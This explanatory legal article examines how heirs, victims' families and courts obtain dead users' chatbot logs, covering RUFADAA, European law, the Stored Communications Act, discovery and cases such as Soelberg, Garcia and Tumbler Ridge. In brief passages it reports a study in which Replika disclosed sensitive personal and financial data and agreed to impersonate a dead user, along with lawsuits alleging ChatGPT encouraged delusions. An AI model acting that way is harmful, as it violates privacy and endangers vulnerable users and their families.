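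A company may refuse a request if it knows that someone has lawfully accessed the account since the request arrived, which is a risk for relatives who already have the dead person's phone. The brother should take legal advice and make any export he is permitted to make before he sends the request, and then leave the account alone. According to the comments, federal courts may not accept a state's decision to treat him as an authorised user, so signing in still carries legal risk after the court appoints him.

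### Company procedures and legacy tools

OpenAI has published instructions for lawyers who want a user's data, but none describes a request from an executor. According to OpenAI's April 2026 guidance on civil requests, the company accepts subpoenas and orders from the Santa Clara Superior Court or the federal court for Northern California. A party with papers from another state must first have a California court adopt them. The papers must go to the company's registered agent, and OpenAI does not accept them by email, by ordinary post or through customer support. OpenAI directs users who want their own data to its export tools or privacy portal.

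A letter under RUFADAA fits neither route, because it isn't a subpoena and its sender isn't the user. The act still allows a representative to make the request by letter or email, and a company can't remove that right by leaving it out of a help page. The brother could send his letter through the privacy portal and also have it delivered to the registered agent, so OpenAI would find it hard to deny receiving it.

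OpenAI already has a process for checking whether someone may act for another person. Under its *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, a legally authorised representative can ask the company to keep someone's personal information out of ChatGPT's answers, and the company may ask for documents proving that authority. The process does not provide chat logs, but it suggests that OpenAI could check an executor's papers without building an entirely new system.

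In *Dead Men Tell No Tales*, van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou (2025) reviewed policies from OpenAI, Anthropic, Character.AI, Replika and other chatbot companies and found little protection or planning for the data of dead users. They proposed that companies let users choose heirs who could receive, transfer or delete the data.

The researchers also asked two chatbots what would happen to a dead person's account. ChatGPT referred them to the company for deletion or transfer, and refused to disclose personal data or impersonate the dead person. But it indicated that someone with access to the account could have the chat history deleted without proving the death. Replika also referred formal requests to support staff, but disclosed sensitive personal and financial information and agreed to impersonate the dead user. These tests were preliminary, and a chatbot's answer is not reliable evidence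 of its company's policy, so it is safer for relatives to get the policy in writing from a person at the company.

Apple lets a user name a Legacy Contact, who can request access to the user's account after their death with a special key and a death certificate. The contact can then see photos, messages, notes, files and device backups for a limited time, but not saved passwords. This access covers the user's Apple account, so it probably won't include ChatGPT conversations stored on OpenAI's servers. It could still lead a relative to screenshots of chats or an old export file.

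Google's Inactive Account Manager notifies a user's chosen contacts once the account has been unused for a period the user set, and lets them download the data the user selected for them. The tool could in principle pass on logs from Gemini, Google's chatbot, but a user who wants that should check that the selected data includes Gemini activity. The shortest waiting period is three months, and Gemini users can set their chats to delete after three months. With both settings, most or all of the chats could be gone by the time the contacts hear from Google. Google decides case by case on requests about dead users who never set up the tool.

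Meta lets Facebook users name a legacy contact to look after their memorial profile. The contact can change the profile picture and may be able to download what the user shared, but can't read private messages. It would be strange if the same contact could read the user's private conversations with Meta's AI assistant.

Under RUFADAA, a choice made in a tool like Google's overrides a will if the user can change that choice at any time. If a father named his daughter in the tool, she could therefore get records that his executor could not. The rule can also work against a family, because a user who told the company to disclose nothing has kept the records from his executor too.

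veda.ng, a personal website, notes that OpenAI has no such tool for an executor to use. A ChatGPT user who wants relatives to have the chats should therefore put it in a will or another signed document. A clear sentence would be: "My personal representative may read the content of all my electronic communications, including my conversations with AI chatbots." Permission to read a Gmail account would not be enough for ChatGPT.

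### What owning the content gives an heir

OpenAI's terms leave users with ownership of what they put into ChatGPT, but, as veda.ng notes, that clause "does not give a widow a download button." Owning the rights in a text does not give anyone a right to demand a copy that someone else holds. For example, a novelist's heirs may own the copyright in letters she sent to a friend, but the friend can still keep the letters.

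The clause still has some use in a RUFADAA request. The act covers only electronic records in which the user had "a right or interest", and it is hard for a company to argue that a chat the user owned falls outside that definition. The representative can also argue that the user had a contractual right to export the chats, which now belongs to the estate. Neither argument satisfies the act's consent requirement for content. Owning the conversation also does not make a reviewer's note the user's property, since the user did not write it and never saw it.

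The Massachusetts bill would go further than a company's terms by making a user's rights in digital assets, including the content of communications, the property of the estate. A judge there would have a better reason to treat the log like a box of letters, although federal law could still prevent disclosure.

### The chats in the Soelberg case

According to police, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Both estates have sued OpenAI. Adams's estate, whose executor is First County Bank, sued in a California state court, as Fortune (2025) reported. Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, sued separately in federal court.

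The plaintiffs say that OpenAI cited a separate confidentiality agreement when it refused to provide the full chats. They also argue that the chats became the property of Soelberg's estate, because OpenAI's terms leave ownership with the user. When the bank sued, OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and promised to review the filings, but its public statement did not explain why it had withheld the logs.

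RUFADAA would treat the two estates differently. Connecticut, where Soelberg lived, has adopted the act. The bank represents the estate of Adams, who had no account, so the act gives it no right to her son's chats. Lyons represents the estate of Soelberg, who held the account, so she could at least demand the account details and the times of the chats. She could also ask for the messages if Soelberg had left some record of consent or a court directed their disclosure.

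If Soelberg accepted the confidentiality agreement when he used ChatGPT, OpenAI could argue that it was part of the terms governing his account and limited what his estate may see. If OpenAI instead wanted the family to sign it before seeing the chats, the company was adding its own condition, because RUFADAA does not include a confidentiality agreement among the documents a company may demand. The act already imposes a duty of confidentiality on representatives.

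Both suits have moved forward, mainly on procedure. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported in February that a San Francisco judge had grouped 12 suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), on the request to coordinate the cases, lists the bank's suit.

OpenAI then asked the federal court to dismiss or pause Lyons's suit because it overlapped with the bank's. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports his reasoning that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death may be a different question from whether it did so in a way that caused her son's, and that OpenAI's knowledge of the two risks may also have differed.

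Because of the ruling, Lyons can seek the logs in her own case without waiting for the state cases. Hagens Berman, the law firm that represents Soelberg's estate, lists the suit as active. Its summary quotes part of a conversation between Soelberg and ChatGPT, so the lawyers have at least some of the text. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI has since given either estate the complete log.

The bank's complaint relied on chats that Soelberg posted online, which are a poor substitute for the full log. He may have chosen the replies he liked most and left out any in which ChatGPT disagreed with him or suggested that he get help. He may equally have left out worse ones. The full log could help either side, and so far only OpenAI is certain to have had it.

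### Megan Garcia and the trade-secret claim

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died in Florida in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. Garcia sued the company that October. In September 2025 she told a US Senate subcommittee that she had not been allowed to see her son's last words because the company claimed they were confidential trade secrets. Her lawyers reportedly did have access to the messages.

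Both accounts can be true if a protective order let only the lawyers and their experts read the messages. Garcia would then have needed the company's agreement or a judge's permission to read what her lawyers had already read.

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because its owner keeps it secret. Character.AI could perhaps claim trade secrecy for its hidden instructions to the chatbot, or for technical data attached to the log. But trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold the messages themselves, because the company had already shown Sewell its replies and he had written the rest. Removing the technical material would have protected the company's design and still let Garcia read the conversation.

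RUFADAA probably would not have entitled her to the messages without a court order. Florida has adopted the act, but a 14-year-old there generally can't make a will, which is the most usual way to give consent, and few teenagers leave any other written permission for a parent to read their chats. The consent rule is therefore least useful when the user was a child.

Garcia, Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026. Settling spares the family a trial, but it also means a judge is unlikely to decide whether a child's final conversation can be a trade secret.

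### How European countries treat heirs

The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Recital 27, part of its introductory text, excludes dead people's data and lets each country make its own rules for it. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* describes the right of access as belonging to the user. An heir therefore needs a basis in national law, and these laws differ considerably between countries.

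In Germany, heirs can get access through inheritance law. A 15-year-old girl died in Berlin in 2012, and her parents wanted to read her Facebook messages to find out whether her death was a suicide. Facebook had turned the account into a memorial page, which locked them out even though they had her password. In July 2018 the Federal Court of Justice ruled for the parents. It held that the girl's contract with Facebook had passed to her heirs like any other contract, and that they could see what she could have seen. Neither the secrecy of communications nor data protection law prevented this, the court held.

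Facebook then gave the parents a USB stick with a PDF of about 14,000 pages. In 2020 the same court ruled that this was not enough. Facebook had to let the parents move through the account as their daughter could have, though they could not post or send messages from it.

The German reasoning applies to chatbots at least as well as it does to Facebook. One of the strongest objections in the Facebook case was that the girl's friends had written to her in confidence, and a chatbot conversation does not normally involve another person. A German user's heir would have a good argument for getting the saved chats without showing that the user had consented. That argument would not obviously extend to safety flags or reviewers' notes, since the user could not see them.

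French data protection law lets people leave directions about what should happen to their data after they die, and a company's terms can't take that right away. If they leave none, the heirs can get information they need to settle the estate, along with digital property or data that resembles family memories. A chatbot conversation might count as a family memory, but the category was clearly meant for things like photographs. Parents who want to know why their child died would have an easier case if they could also show that they needed the log to settle the estate.

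Italy lets other people exercise a dead person's GDPR rights if they have an interest of their own, act to protect the dead person, or have family reasons that deserve protection. For online services, the user can prohibit this in writing, but that can't stop others from defending their interests in court. In 2021 a court in Milan accepted two parents' wish to preserve their dead son's memory as sufficient reason to order Apple to help them get into his iCloud account, where they hoped to find his photos and recipes.

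The Italian provision for people with an interest of their own might also help a victim's family. In the invented case, the neighbour's husband has an obvious interest in what the killer wrote about his wife, although he is neither the killer's relative nor her heir. A court might well decide that the killer's privacy, or that of other people in the chats, outweighs his interest. In the United States, RUFADAA would not allow him to request the logs.

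In Spain, relatives, people similarly close to the user, and heirs can request access unless the user prohibited it. If the user was a child, parents or other legal representatives can ask, as can public prosecutors acting within their powers. A Spanish mother in Garcia's position would not need her son's written consent to read his messages.

Italy and Spain may also give families more of the record than Germany does. Their rules pass on the GDPR's right of access, which covers personal data that a company holds about someone, including data the person never saw. A safety score attached to a user's chats and a reviewer's note about the user both look like personal data. The company could object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or information about other people, but it would have to consider the request rather than limit the family to the chat history.

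Requesters in Europe also need to take care to contact the right company. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for the data of users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and OpenAI requires anyone with formal legal papers about those users to serve them on its agent in Dublin under Irish and cross-border rules. A mother in Madrid could send her access request through the online privacy portal. If the company refused and she won a court order in Spain, she would have to serve it in Ireland.

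## Whether US communications privacy law forbids disclosure

A US chatbot company that declines to release a log can argue that a federal law, the Stored Communications Act, forbids disclosure. Congress passed the Act in 1986. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Snap, Inc. v. The Superior Court of San Diego County* (2024), lawmakers worried that messages on a company's computers would have less legal protection than papers in a home. They also wanted to preserve police access and avoid discouraging new technology. They had email and outsourced data processing in mind, and courts now have to decide whether the Act also covers chatbots.

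### What the Act forbids

The Act covers two kinds of service. An electronic communication service gives its users "the ability to send or receive wire or electronic communications". Email is the standard example. A remote computing service offers the public "computer storage or processing services by means of an electronic communications system". In 1986 that meant firms that stored and processed other businesses' records, and the closest equivalent today is cloud storage. One company can provide both services, so a court looks at what it was doing with the particular message.

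Section 2702 bars both kinds of company from knowingly disclosing the contents of certain communications to anyone. An electronic communication service must protect a message only while it is in "electronic storage", which means either temporary storage on the way to the recipient or storage as a backup. A remote computing service must protect material that it holds on a customer's behalf "solely for the purpose of providing storage or computer processing services", and only if it has no authority to access the contents in order to provide some other service. If a message meets neither test, the company can't use the Act to resist a valid subpoena.

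Contents include any information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. A reviewer's note summarising a chat would probably count as contents, but a record that someone reviewed the account on 3 June probably would not. The Act lets a company give non-content records to private parties. In *Snap*, the company that runs Snapchat agreed to produce basic subscriber information but refused to produce messages.

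Users can sue a company that breaks the ban. A company that relies in good faith on a court order has a defence, which gives it another reason to wait for an order before disclosing anything.

### The exceptions

Section 2702 also lists the circumstances in which a company may disclose contents. Four of them matter most after a death. The company may disclose a message:

- to the person it was meant for, or that person's agent
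- with the "lawful consent" of the sender or the recipient or, for a remote computing service, the subscriber
- to a government body that follows the procedures in section 2703, such as getting a warrant
- to a government body in an emergency, if the company believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay.

The emergency exception lets a company go to the police without waiting for a warrant, but does not require it to. If OpenAI had believed the danger was urgent, the Act would not have stopped it from warning the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter. After a death, the exception is of little use unless someone else is still at risk, and relatives can never use it because it allows disclosure only to a government body.

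The Stored Communications Act's list of exceptions does not include civil subpoenas. Section 2703 sets out how government bodies can compel disclosure, but the Act has no equivalent for private litigants. Courts have generally treated the omission as deliberate. MLex's *Snap, Meta say defense lawyers, professors misinterpret Stored Communications Act* (2025) quotes Snap and Meta's claim that every court to consider the question has found that the Act blocks civil and criminal subpoenas unless an exception applies.

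The Act can protect messages even when the company holding them is being sued. In 2008, when the media company Viacom was suing YouTube for copyright infringement, a federal judge in New York refused to make YouTube produce its users' private videos.

These limits apply to the company providing the service. They don't stop a court from ordering a living user to export a chat and hand it over. After the user's death, the personal representative is the obvious person to ask, if they can get the chats.

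### Consent on behalf of the dead

John Ajemian died in a cycling accident in 2006 without leaving a will. His brother and sister, as his personal representatives, asked Yahoo for the contents of his email account, and the company refused. In 2017 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled in *Ajemian v. Yahoo* that the Act did not prohibit disclosure, because the representatives could give lawful consent for him.

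Yahoo argued that only the user could consent. The court noted that Congress wrote "lawful consent" and could have written "actual consent" if it had meant that. It also reasoned that state law has long governed dead people's property and lets representatives make decisions about it. On Yahoo's reading, nobody could have consented to releasing the emails of someone who died without leaving instructions, however much the estate needed them.

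But the family did not get the emails. Section 2702 says a company "may" disclose messages when it has consent, so consent lifts the ban on disclosure but does not require the company to disclose. The court sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether Yahoo's terms of service allowed it to refuse. Chief Justice Ralph Gants would have ruled for the family outright.

A federal judge in California had drawn the same distinction in 2012. The family of Sahar Daftary, who had died in England, wanted her Facebook messages for a coroner's inquest. The judge held that even valid consent could not force Facebook to produce them, although Facebook was free to accept the family's consent and disclose them voluntarily.

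California's state courts have been more helpful to people who have both consent and a subpoena. In *Negro v. Superior Court* (2014), an appeals court rejected Google's argument that the Act still protected it from civil discovery after a user had agreed to disclosure, even though he had agreed only because another court ordered him to. Under this approach, consent lifts the Act's ban on disclosure, and the subpoena then requires the company to disclose. In *Facebook, Inc. v. Superior Court* (2020), Chief Justice Tani Cantil-Sakauye recalled an earlier, similar ruling that Facebook could not use the Act to block a subpoena for posts a user had made public. The same reasoning might apply to a chat that the user published through a sharing link.

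If the brother in the invented case is in a lawsuit to which the chats are relevant, he could consent as his sister's representative and serve the company with a California subpoena. This seems more promising than a letter alone, but the California court would have to accept *Ajemian*, which is not binding outside Massachusetts.

### Whether a chatbot fits the definitions

A ChatGPT user sends and receives text over the internet, so at first sight the service fits the definition of an electronic communication service. Pfefferkorn, in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, concludes that prompts and replies are contents under the Act. Courts have already accepted that search engine queries and information entered in website forms can be contents. Pfefferkorn also quotes Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, two experts on digital surveillance law, who argue from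 the Act's legislative history that a prompt can be the contents of a communication "even if there is no second party".

Some decisions go the other way. In 2005 a federal judge in New York held that the airline JetBlue was neither kind of service, although customers sent it information through its website. The comparison with JetBlue has the same weakness as the one with a bank, because JetBlue used messages only to sell flights.

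The requirement of electronic storage, which covers messages in transit and backups, is harder to meet. A chat from last month is no longer in transit. It may not be a backup either, because the company's copy is usually the one the user opens. In 2004 the federal appeals court for the western states suggested that a message is not stored for backup if the service is the only place the user keeps it. So even if ChatGPT is an electronic communication service, that status may not bring most of its saved chats under the ban.

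The rules for remote computing fit a saved log better, because a chatbot company processes what the user types and stores the result. The Act also expressly covers material "created by means of computer processing" of a customer's communications, which describes a chatbot's reply fairly well. Pfefferkorn writes that Salgado and Pell consider AI companies to be at least remote computing services.

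But a log in this category loses its protection if the company may access it to provide other services. OpenAI uses consumers' chats to train its models unless they opt out, and its staff read some chats that its safety systems flag. The safety review may not matter much, because the judge in the YouTube case treated the company's power to find and delete infringing videos as part of providing storage, and a chatbot company could defend its review in the same way. Training is harder to defend as storage or processing for the person who wrote the chat, because it is work on a future model.

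As a result, the Act might protect a nurse's conversation on a hospital account but not the same conversation on the nurse's free account, because OpenAI does not train on its business customers' chats by default. Deleted chats might have the weakest protection. If a company keeps a chat for legal or security reasons after the user has deleted it, it is difficult to say that the company is holding it solely to provide storage to that user.

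At least one part of the US government has behaved as though the Act applies. Pfefferkorn describes a Homeland Security agent's application for a warrant to search OpenAI's records. The application cited the Act's provisions on both kinds of service, but Pfefferkorn acknowledges that the agent may have copied the wording from a standard form. The FBI also used a warrant to get a suspect's Grok prompts from xAI, but that warrant is sealed, so outsiders can't tell which law it relied on.

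### The company as the other party

Another objection to coverage is that a chatbot company takes part in the conversation instead of carrying messages between other people.

Even if the Act covered such an exchange, this argument could leave it with little effect. The recipient of a message can consent to its disclosure. If OpenAI is the recipient of every prompt and the sender of every reply, it could consent to releasing any conversation. The neighbour's husband could then argue that OpenAI was choosing to keep the chats from him.

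Congress probably did not want a privacy law that the company could exempt itself from. A cloud storage company also receives the files its customers upload, and nobody thinks of it as the intended reader. Salgado and Pell describe a prompt as something sent for processing, with no second party required, which fits this comparison. Their account fits less well with a person who talks to a chatbot every night and thinks of it as a friend, though even that user presumably isn't writing to the company's staff. The party argument is serious, but the wording of the Act gives more support to the argument from the company's own use of the chats.

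### *Snap v. Superior Court* and the business-model argument

The most important ruling on that argument came from a murder case. Adrian Pina, awaiting trial for killing his brother Samuel, wanted Samuel's messages and posts from Snapchat, Facebook and Instagram. The defence hoped to show that Samuel had been violent. Snap and Meta said the Act prevented disclosure, although their lawyers agreed they would have complied with a valid search warrant for the same material. The prosecutor did not oppose Pina's request but would not seek the records for the defence.

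In July 2024 the California Court of Appeal ruled that the Act did not apply to the material, using an argument that Cantil-Sakauye had explored in 2020. Snap and Meta had their users' permission to use content for the companies' own purposes, such as improving services or, in Meta's case, targeting advertisements. The court reasoned that the companies therefore did not hold the content "solely" to provide storage or processing, so the rules for remote computing did not protect it. The court applied similar reasoning to electronic communication services, concluding that storage that also served the company's own business was outside the Act's definition of electronic storage.

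The ruling required Snap and Meta to send the messages to the trial judge, who would decide which ones Pina's defence could see. The court also stressed that the companies' contracts with their users still limited what they could disclose voluntarily.

Snap warned that this interpretation would remove protection from an enormous number of stored messages and force companies to choose between checking their services for harmful material and keeping their users' legal protection. The court replied that Snap had not explained what the disastrous consequences would be. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, urged the California Supreme Court to reverse the decision, arguing that users can reasonably expect privacy even though providers can access their messages. The ACLU of Northern California, a civil-liberties group, argued in its *Application for Leave to File Amici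 Curiae Brief* (2025) that a message remains protected even if the provider also uses it for business. An article in Lawfare also called for reversal and urged Congress to update the Act.

Pina's lawyers answered that records should not become harder to get just because they are online. MLex's *Snap, Meta can't shield information because it's digital* (2025) reports that they compared such records to the contents of a safety deposit box, which can be subpoenaed.

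The critics have a good point about email and other messaging. The word "solely" appears in the rules for remote computing but not in the definition of electronic storage, so a backup copy that also helps the company's business could still meet that definition. This point helps less for chatbots, because a saved log fits the remote computing rules better. If the court's reasoning stands, a company that trains on its users' chats will have difficulty claiming the Act's protection for those chats.

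The California Supreme Court may overturn the 2024 opinion. It agreed to review the case on 18 September 2024, and the parties finished their main briefs the following January, according to GMSR's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*. The California Supreme Court (2026) still listed the case as pending on 31 July 2026. Until the court decides, lawyers in California can cite the 2024 opinion for its reasoning, but trial judges do not have to follow it. The case concerns a criminal defendant's subpoena to social media companies, so even a final ruling might not settle how the law applies to a civil subpoena to a chatbot company. Other states and the federal courts could still read the federal law differently.

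### The December 2026 ruling

On 3 December 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ruled on OpenAI's request to seal the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats. OpenAI had cited the Stored Communications Act as one reason to seal them, but CP24 reported that the judge found the company had failed to show that the Act applied to ChatGPT.

This is a setback for OpenAI, but it is narrower than a finding that the Act does not cover chatbots. A party that wants to keep court records secret has to justify it, so OpenAI could have lost only because its argument was incomplete. CP24 does not report the judge's reasoning on the Act. The chats were also already before the court, and the judge was deciding whether the public could read them. Most families need a judge to decide whether the company must hand the chats over at all.

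The finding doesn't bind other judges, even in the same federal district. But plaintiffs will certainly cite it, and OpenAI will need a fuller answer next time. If OpenAI relies on the rules for remote computing, it may have to argue that it isn't authorised to use the chats for anything beyond storage and processing. Its own terms on training would make that awkward.

### What the answer would change

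The table shows the likely legal position of each person who might ask for the contents of a log, assuming that no other law or privilege prevents disclosure.

| Who is asking | If the Act covers the log | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Executor | Needs lawful consent, which a court may let the executor give; the company may still refuse without an order or subpoena | RUFADAA treats the log as an ordinary digital asset, which the company must disclose by default |
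| Victim's family, in a suit against someone else | A civil subpoena to the company is not enough without consent | A subpoena can work if the chats are relevant and the request is reasonable |
| Victim's family, in a suit against the company | The company can object to discovery, as YouTube did | Ordinary discovery rules apply |
| Police | Need a warrant for contents in practice; can require the company to preserve them | Still generally need a warrant, but lose the Act's preservation power |

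An executor therefore has the most to gain from a ruling that the Act does not apply. OpenAI might prefer to avoid that ruling in a dispute with an estate, even though it would rather not be bound by the Act when deciding whom to warn about a dangerous user.

The neighbour's husband might have a way to get the chats even if the Act does apply. Suppose he sues the estate of the woman who killed his wife. He could ask the judge to order the killer's brother, as the estate's representative, to consent to disclosure, and then send the company a subpoena. *Negro* supports the view that court-ordered consent can be lawful, and *Ajemian* supports the view that a representative can give consent. No rule guarantees that a judge would combine the two. The brother, who has to protect the estate, would probably resist.

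If the husband sues the chatbot company instead, the YouTube decision could make the logs harder to get, but it hasn't made chatbot logs unobtainable. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, the company had to produce 20 million de-identified logs. According to the National Law Review, Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's privacy objection partly because users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to the company. That reasoning was about privacy in general, so it does not settle whether the Act would protect one named user's chats.

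The answer has less effect on whether detectives need a warrant. As the California Court of Appeal noted in *Snap*, federal case law requires a warrant for private electronic communications, and California has its own law that generally does the same. The greater risk to an investigation is that, if the Act does not apply, the company could ignore a preservation request under section 2703(f). Police would then need a court order or the company's cooperation before the deletion period ended.

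A company outside the Act could also contact the police more freely before anyone died. It would no longer need to believe that an emergency required disclosure without delay, although its promises to users and other privacy laws would still apply. EFF worries that the *Snap* ruling would let such a company disclose messages to anyone else as well. The court thought the market would prevent that, because a company known for giving away its users' messages would soon lose those users.

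## Obtaining and unsealing the record through a lawsuit

A family that sues a chatbot company can use discovery to demand the whole log, along with the safety flags and reviewers' notes that an executor probably can't get. A lawsuit takes far longer than a written request, though, and the family may not be allowed to share the log even after obtaining it.

### From the complaint to the full log

Suppose the neighbour's husband in the invented case sues the company. His complaint, the document that opens the lawsuit, must state enough facts to make his claim plausible, though it doesn't have to prove them. He therefore needs some evidence before he can demand the rest, and the company has nearly all of it.

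So far, plaintiffs have started with whatever they could find, such as the chats that Suzanne Adams's son had posted online. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in California in April 2025, found his chats on his phone. The husband has no such phone to search. In Texas, he could ask a court to let him question witnesses to investigate whether he has a claim before he sues. California doesn't allow discovery before a lawsuit for that purpose.

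The company will probably ask the judge to dismiss the case, and some judges delay discovery until they have ruled on that request. Once discovery begins, the husband can send written requests for documents, and in federal court the company normally has 30 days to agree or object. Besides the log and its technical data, he should ask for records that were never part of the conversation, such as the company's rules on when to call the police, its tests of the model update and staff messages about closing the flag. Discovery can reach even personal documents. In the copyright case against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to hand over parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

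Companies usually object that a request is irrelevant or too much work. Federal judges weigh the likely value of the records against the burden of producing them, and consider which side has better access to the information. That last factor favours the husband, since the company may have the only copy. Burden is a weaker reason to withhold one account's chats than to resist a request for every staff message about the update. For the staff messages, the lawyers will often compromise on a list of employees and search terms.

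Privilege may be harder to overcome. A company can withhold confidential communications in which its staff sought legal advice, so if a lawyer helped decide whether to call the police, the husband might never see part of that discussion. The company would still have to produce the flag itself. If the two sides can't agree on what else to produce, he can ask the judge to order the company to produce more.

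People who sue later may benefit from these early disputes. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the lawyers behind four new private suits expect the cases to join the coordinated proceeding in California's state courts. One judge can then settle common questions, such as access to OpenAI's safety policies, for all the plaintiffs, although each family still needs its own relative's log.

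### Reading the log without being free to use it

Before the company produces anything sensitive, it will ask for a protective order. The Northern California federal court's model order lets litigants use confidential material "only for prosecuting, defending, or attempting to settle this litigation". When the case ends, they generally have 60 days to return or destroy it.

Under an order like this, the husband could read what the killer wrote about his wife but couldn't show it to a legislator who wanted to change the law. Stricter orders, like the one that may have kept Megan Garcia from her son's last messages, let only lawyers and their experts see some documents. The US Supreme Court upheld limits of this kind in *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), when a newspaper wanted to publish information it had obtained as a defendant. The Court reasoned that because the newspaper had the information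 only through discovery, a judge with good cause could restrict how the newspaper used it.

The restriction applies even when the same lawyers handle several cases. Jay Edelson's firm represents Adams's estate, the Raine family and victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting. If a confidential document in one case showed how OpenAI handles safety flags, the firm couldn't simply quote it in another. The firm could ask the judge in the first case to relax the order. The federal appeals court for the western states strongly favours sharing evidence with people in related lawsuits, but a safety investigator who isn't suing anyone would have more trouble relying on that policy.

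The model order does not cover information that someone had before the company produced it. A family with its own export can therefore keep sharing it with anyone, unless another duty of confidentiality prevents it. This is a good reason to make a lawful export before suing.

The question of public release arises when someone files part of the log in court. Judges in the western federal courts generally require "compelling reasons" to seal a document closely connected to the merits of a case, even if both sides want it sealed. They also expect the party asking for secrecy to identify the particular passages it wants sealed. In an authors' lawsuit against Meta, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion to Seal* kept four exhibits sealed and made one public. The judge refused to seal all of another exhibit but was willing to consider a narrower request.

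Courts do not always give technical secrets more protection. In the copyright case, OpenAI asked to seal parts of filings that it said contained "highly sensitive technological markers". Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Shield ‘Sensitive’ Files From Public Eye in IP Suit* (2025).

### Settlement and arbitration

A settlement can keep the log private permanently if the company pays, the family returns the documents, and both sides promise not to discuss them. When all the plaintiffs are adults, a judge usually doesn't have to approve the deal, so nobody considers whether the public has an interest in the record. A family can reasonably accept these terms because it needs the money and an end to the case, while publishing the log would mostly benefit strangers.

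Some states limit this kind of secrecy. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act forbids court orders that conceal a public hazard, and it makes private agreements to conceal one unenforceable. A public hazard includes a product that has caused injury and is likely to do so again. A plaintiff would have to persuade a judge that a chatbot meets this definition.

In arbitration, a private decision-maker replaces the judge, there is no public court file, and discovery is usually narrower. OpenAI's consumer terms require most US users to arbitrate disputes unless they opted out in time. At the Senate hearing where Garcia testified, another mother said Character.AI had forced her family's case into arbitration under terms her son had supposedly accepted at 15.

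An executor who brings the dead user's own claims may face the same clause. Relatives who sue for their own loss have a better chance of staying in court, because California courts have generally held that the dead person's agreement does not bind them. A victim like the neighbour never accepted the company's terms, so her husband may be the person best placed to pursue the log in open court, even though he has no right to it under estate law.

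### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, the Tumbler Ridge shooter, in June 2025 and did not tell the police. One lawsuit alleges that the company's systems had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning" (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI says it learned of the second account only after the shooting.

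On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was deeply sorry the company had not alerted the police to the banned account.

Field's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting* (2026) reports that seven families sued OpenAI in federal court in California on 29 April. On 2 September another 30 people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed their own complaints. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reported that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed these suits on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation, a private negotiation with a neutral go-between. If the mediation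 had succeeded, the chats might never have reached a court file.

British Columbia then sued as well. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reported on 21 September that OpenAI had refused the province's request for the records. By early December, the province and its fellow plaintiffs had attached the complete chat logs to a court filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The province seems to have obtained the logs through the lawsuit after its request failed.

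The plaintiffs also need records of what happened inside OpenAI. They allege that its investigations team found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that managers overruled the team. The September complaints allege that public relations and policy staff made the decision and that Altman approved it. One of them makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning the plaintiff believes it but can't yet show it directly.

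Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that politics or public relations played any part in the decision. Staff messages from the time could settle this dispute. But Kwon told Bond that the investigations team and the legal department both report to him, so OpenAI will probably claim privilege over some of those messages.

OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims so that the plaintiffs could bring them in British Columbia instead. It argued that many witnesses and records are there, and that a local court could compel them more easily. That argument is fair for police, school and medical records, but the evidence about the banned account is more likely to be in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The move would also affect secrecy, because people who obtain documents through discovery in British Columbia are automatically bound not to use them outside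 the case, even if no one asks for a protective order.

### The ruling of 3 December 2026

The plaintiffs quoted the chats in their amended complaints and in their briefs against moving the cases. OpenAI and Altman asked the court to keep the logs sealed. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that OpenAI and Altman had not shown compelling reasons that outweighed the public's interest in access, and called a "blanket" request "particularly inappropriate" when the press had already published many of the conversations. The magazine *Mother Jones* had run two articles about them that autumn.

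OpenAI gave three grounds for secrecy. It cited the continuing RCMP investigation, but neither the police nor the province had asked for sealing, and the province opposed it. It cited British Columbia's privacy law, but the judge dismissed this as a "vague reference" and noted that nobody in the province had asserted a privacy interest in more than a month. It also cited the Stored Communications Act, but did not show that the Act applies to ChatGPT. Bot Mutiny adds that OpenAI also did not show that it was unable to consent to disclosure.

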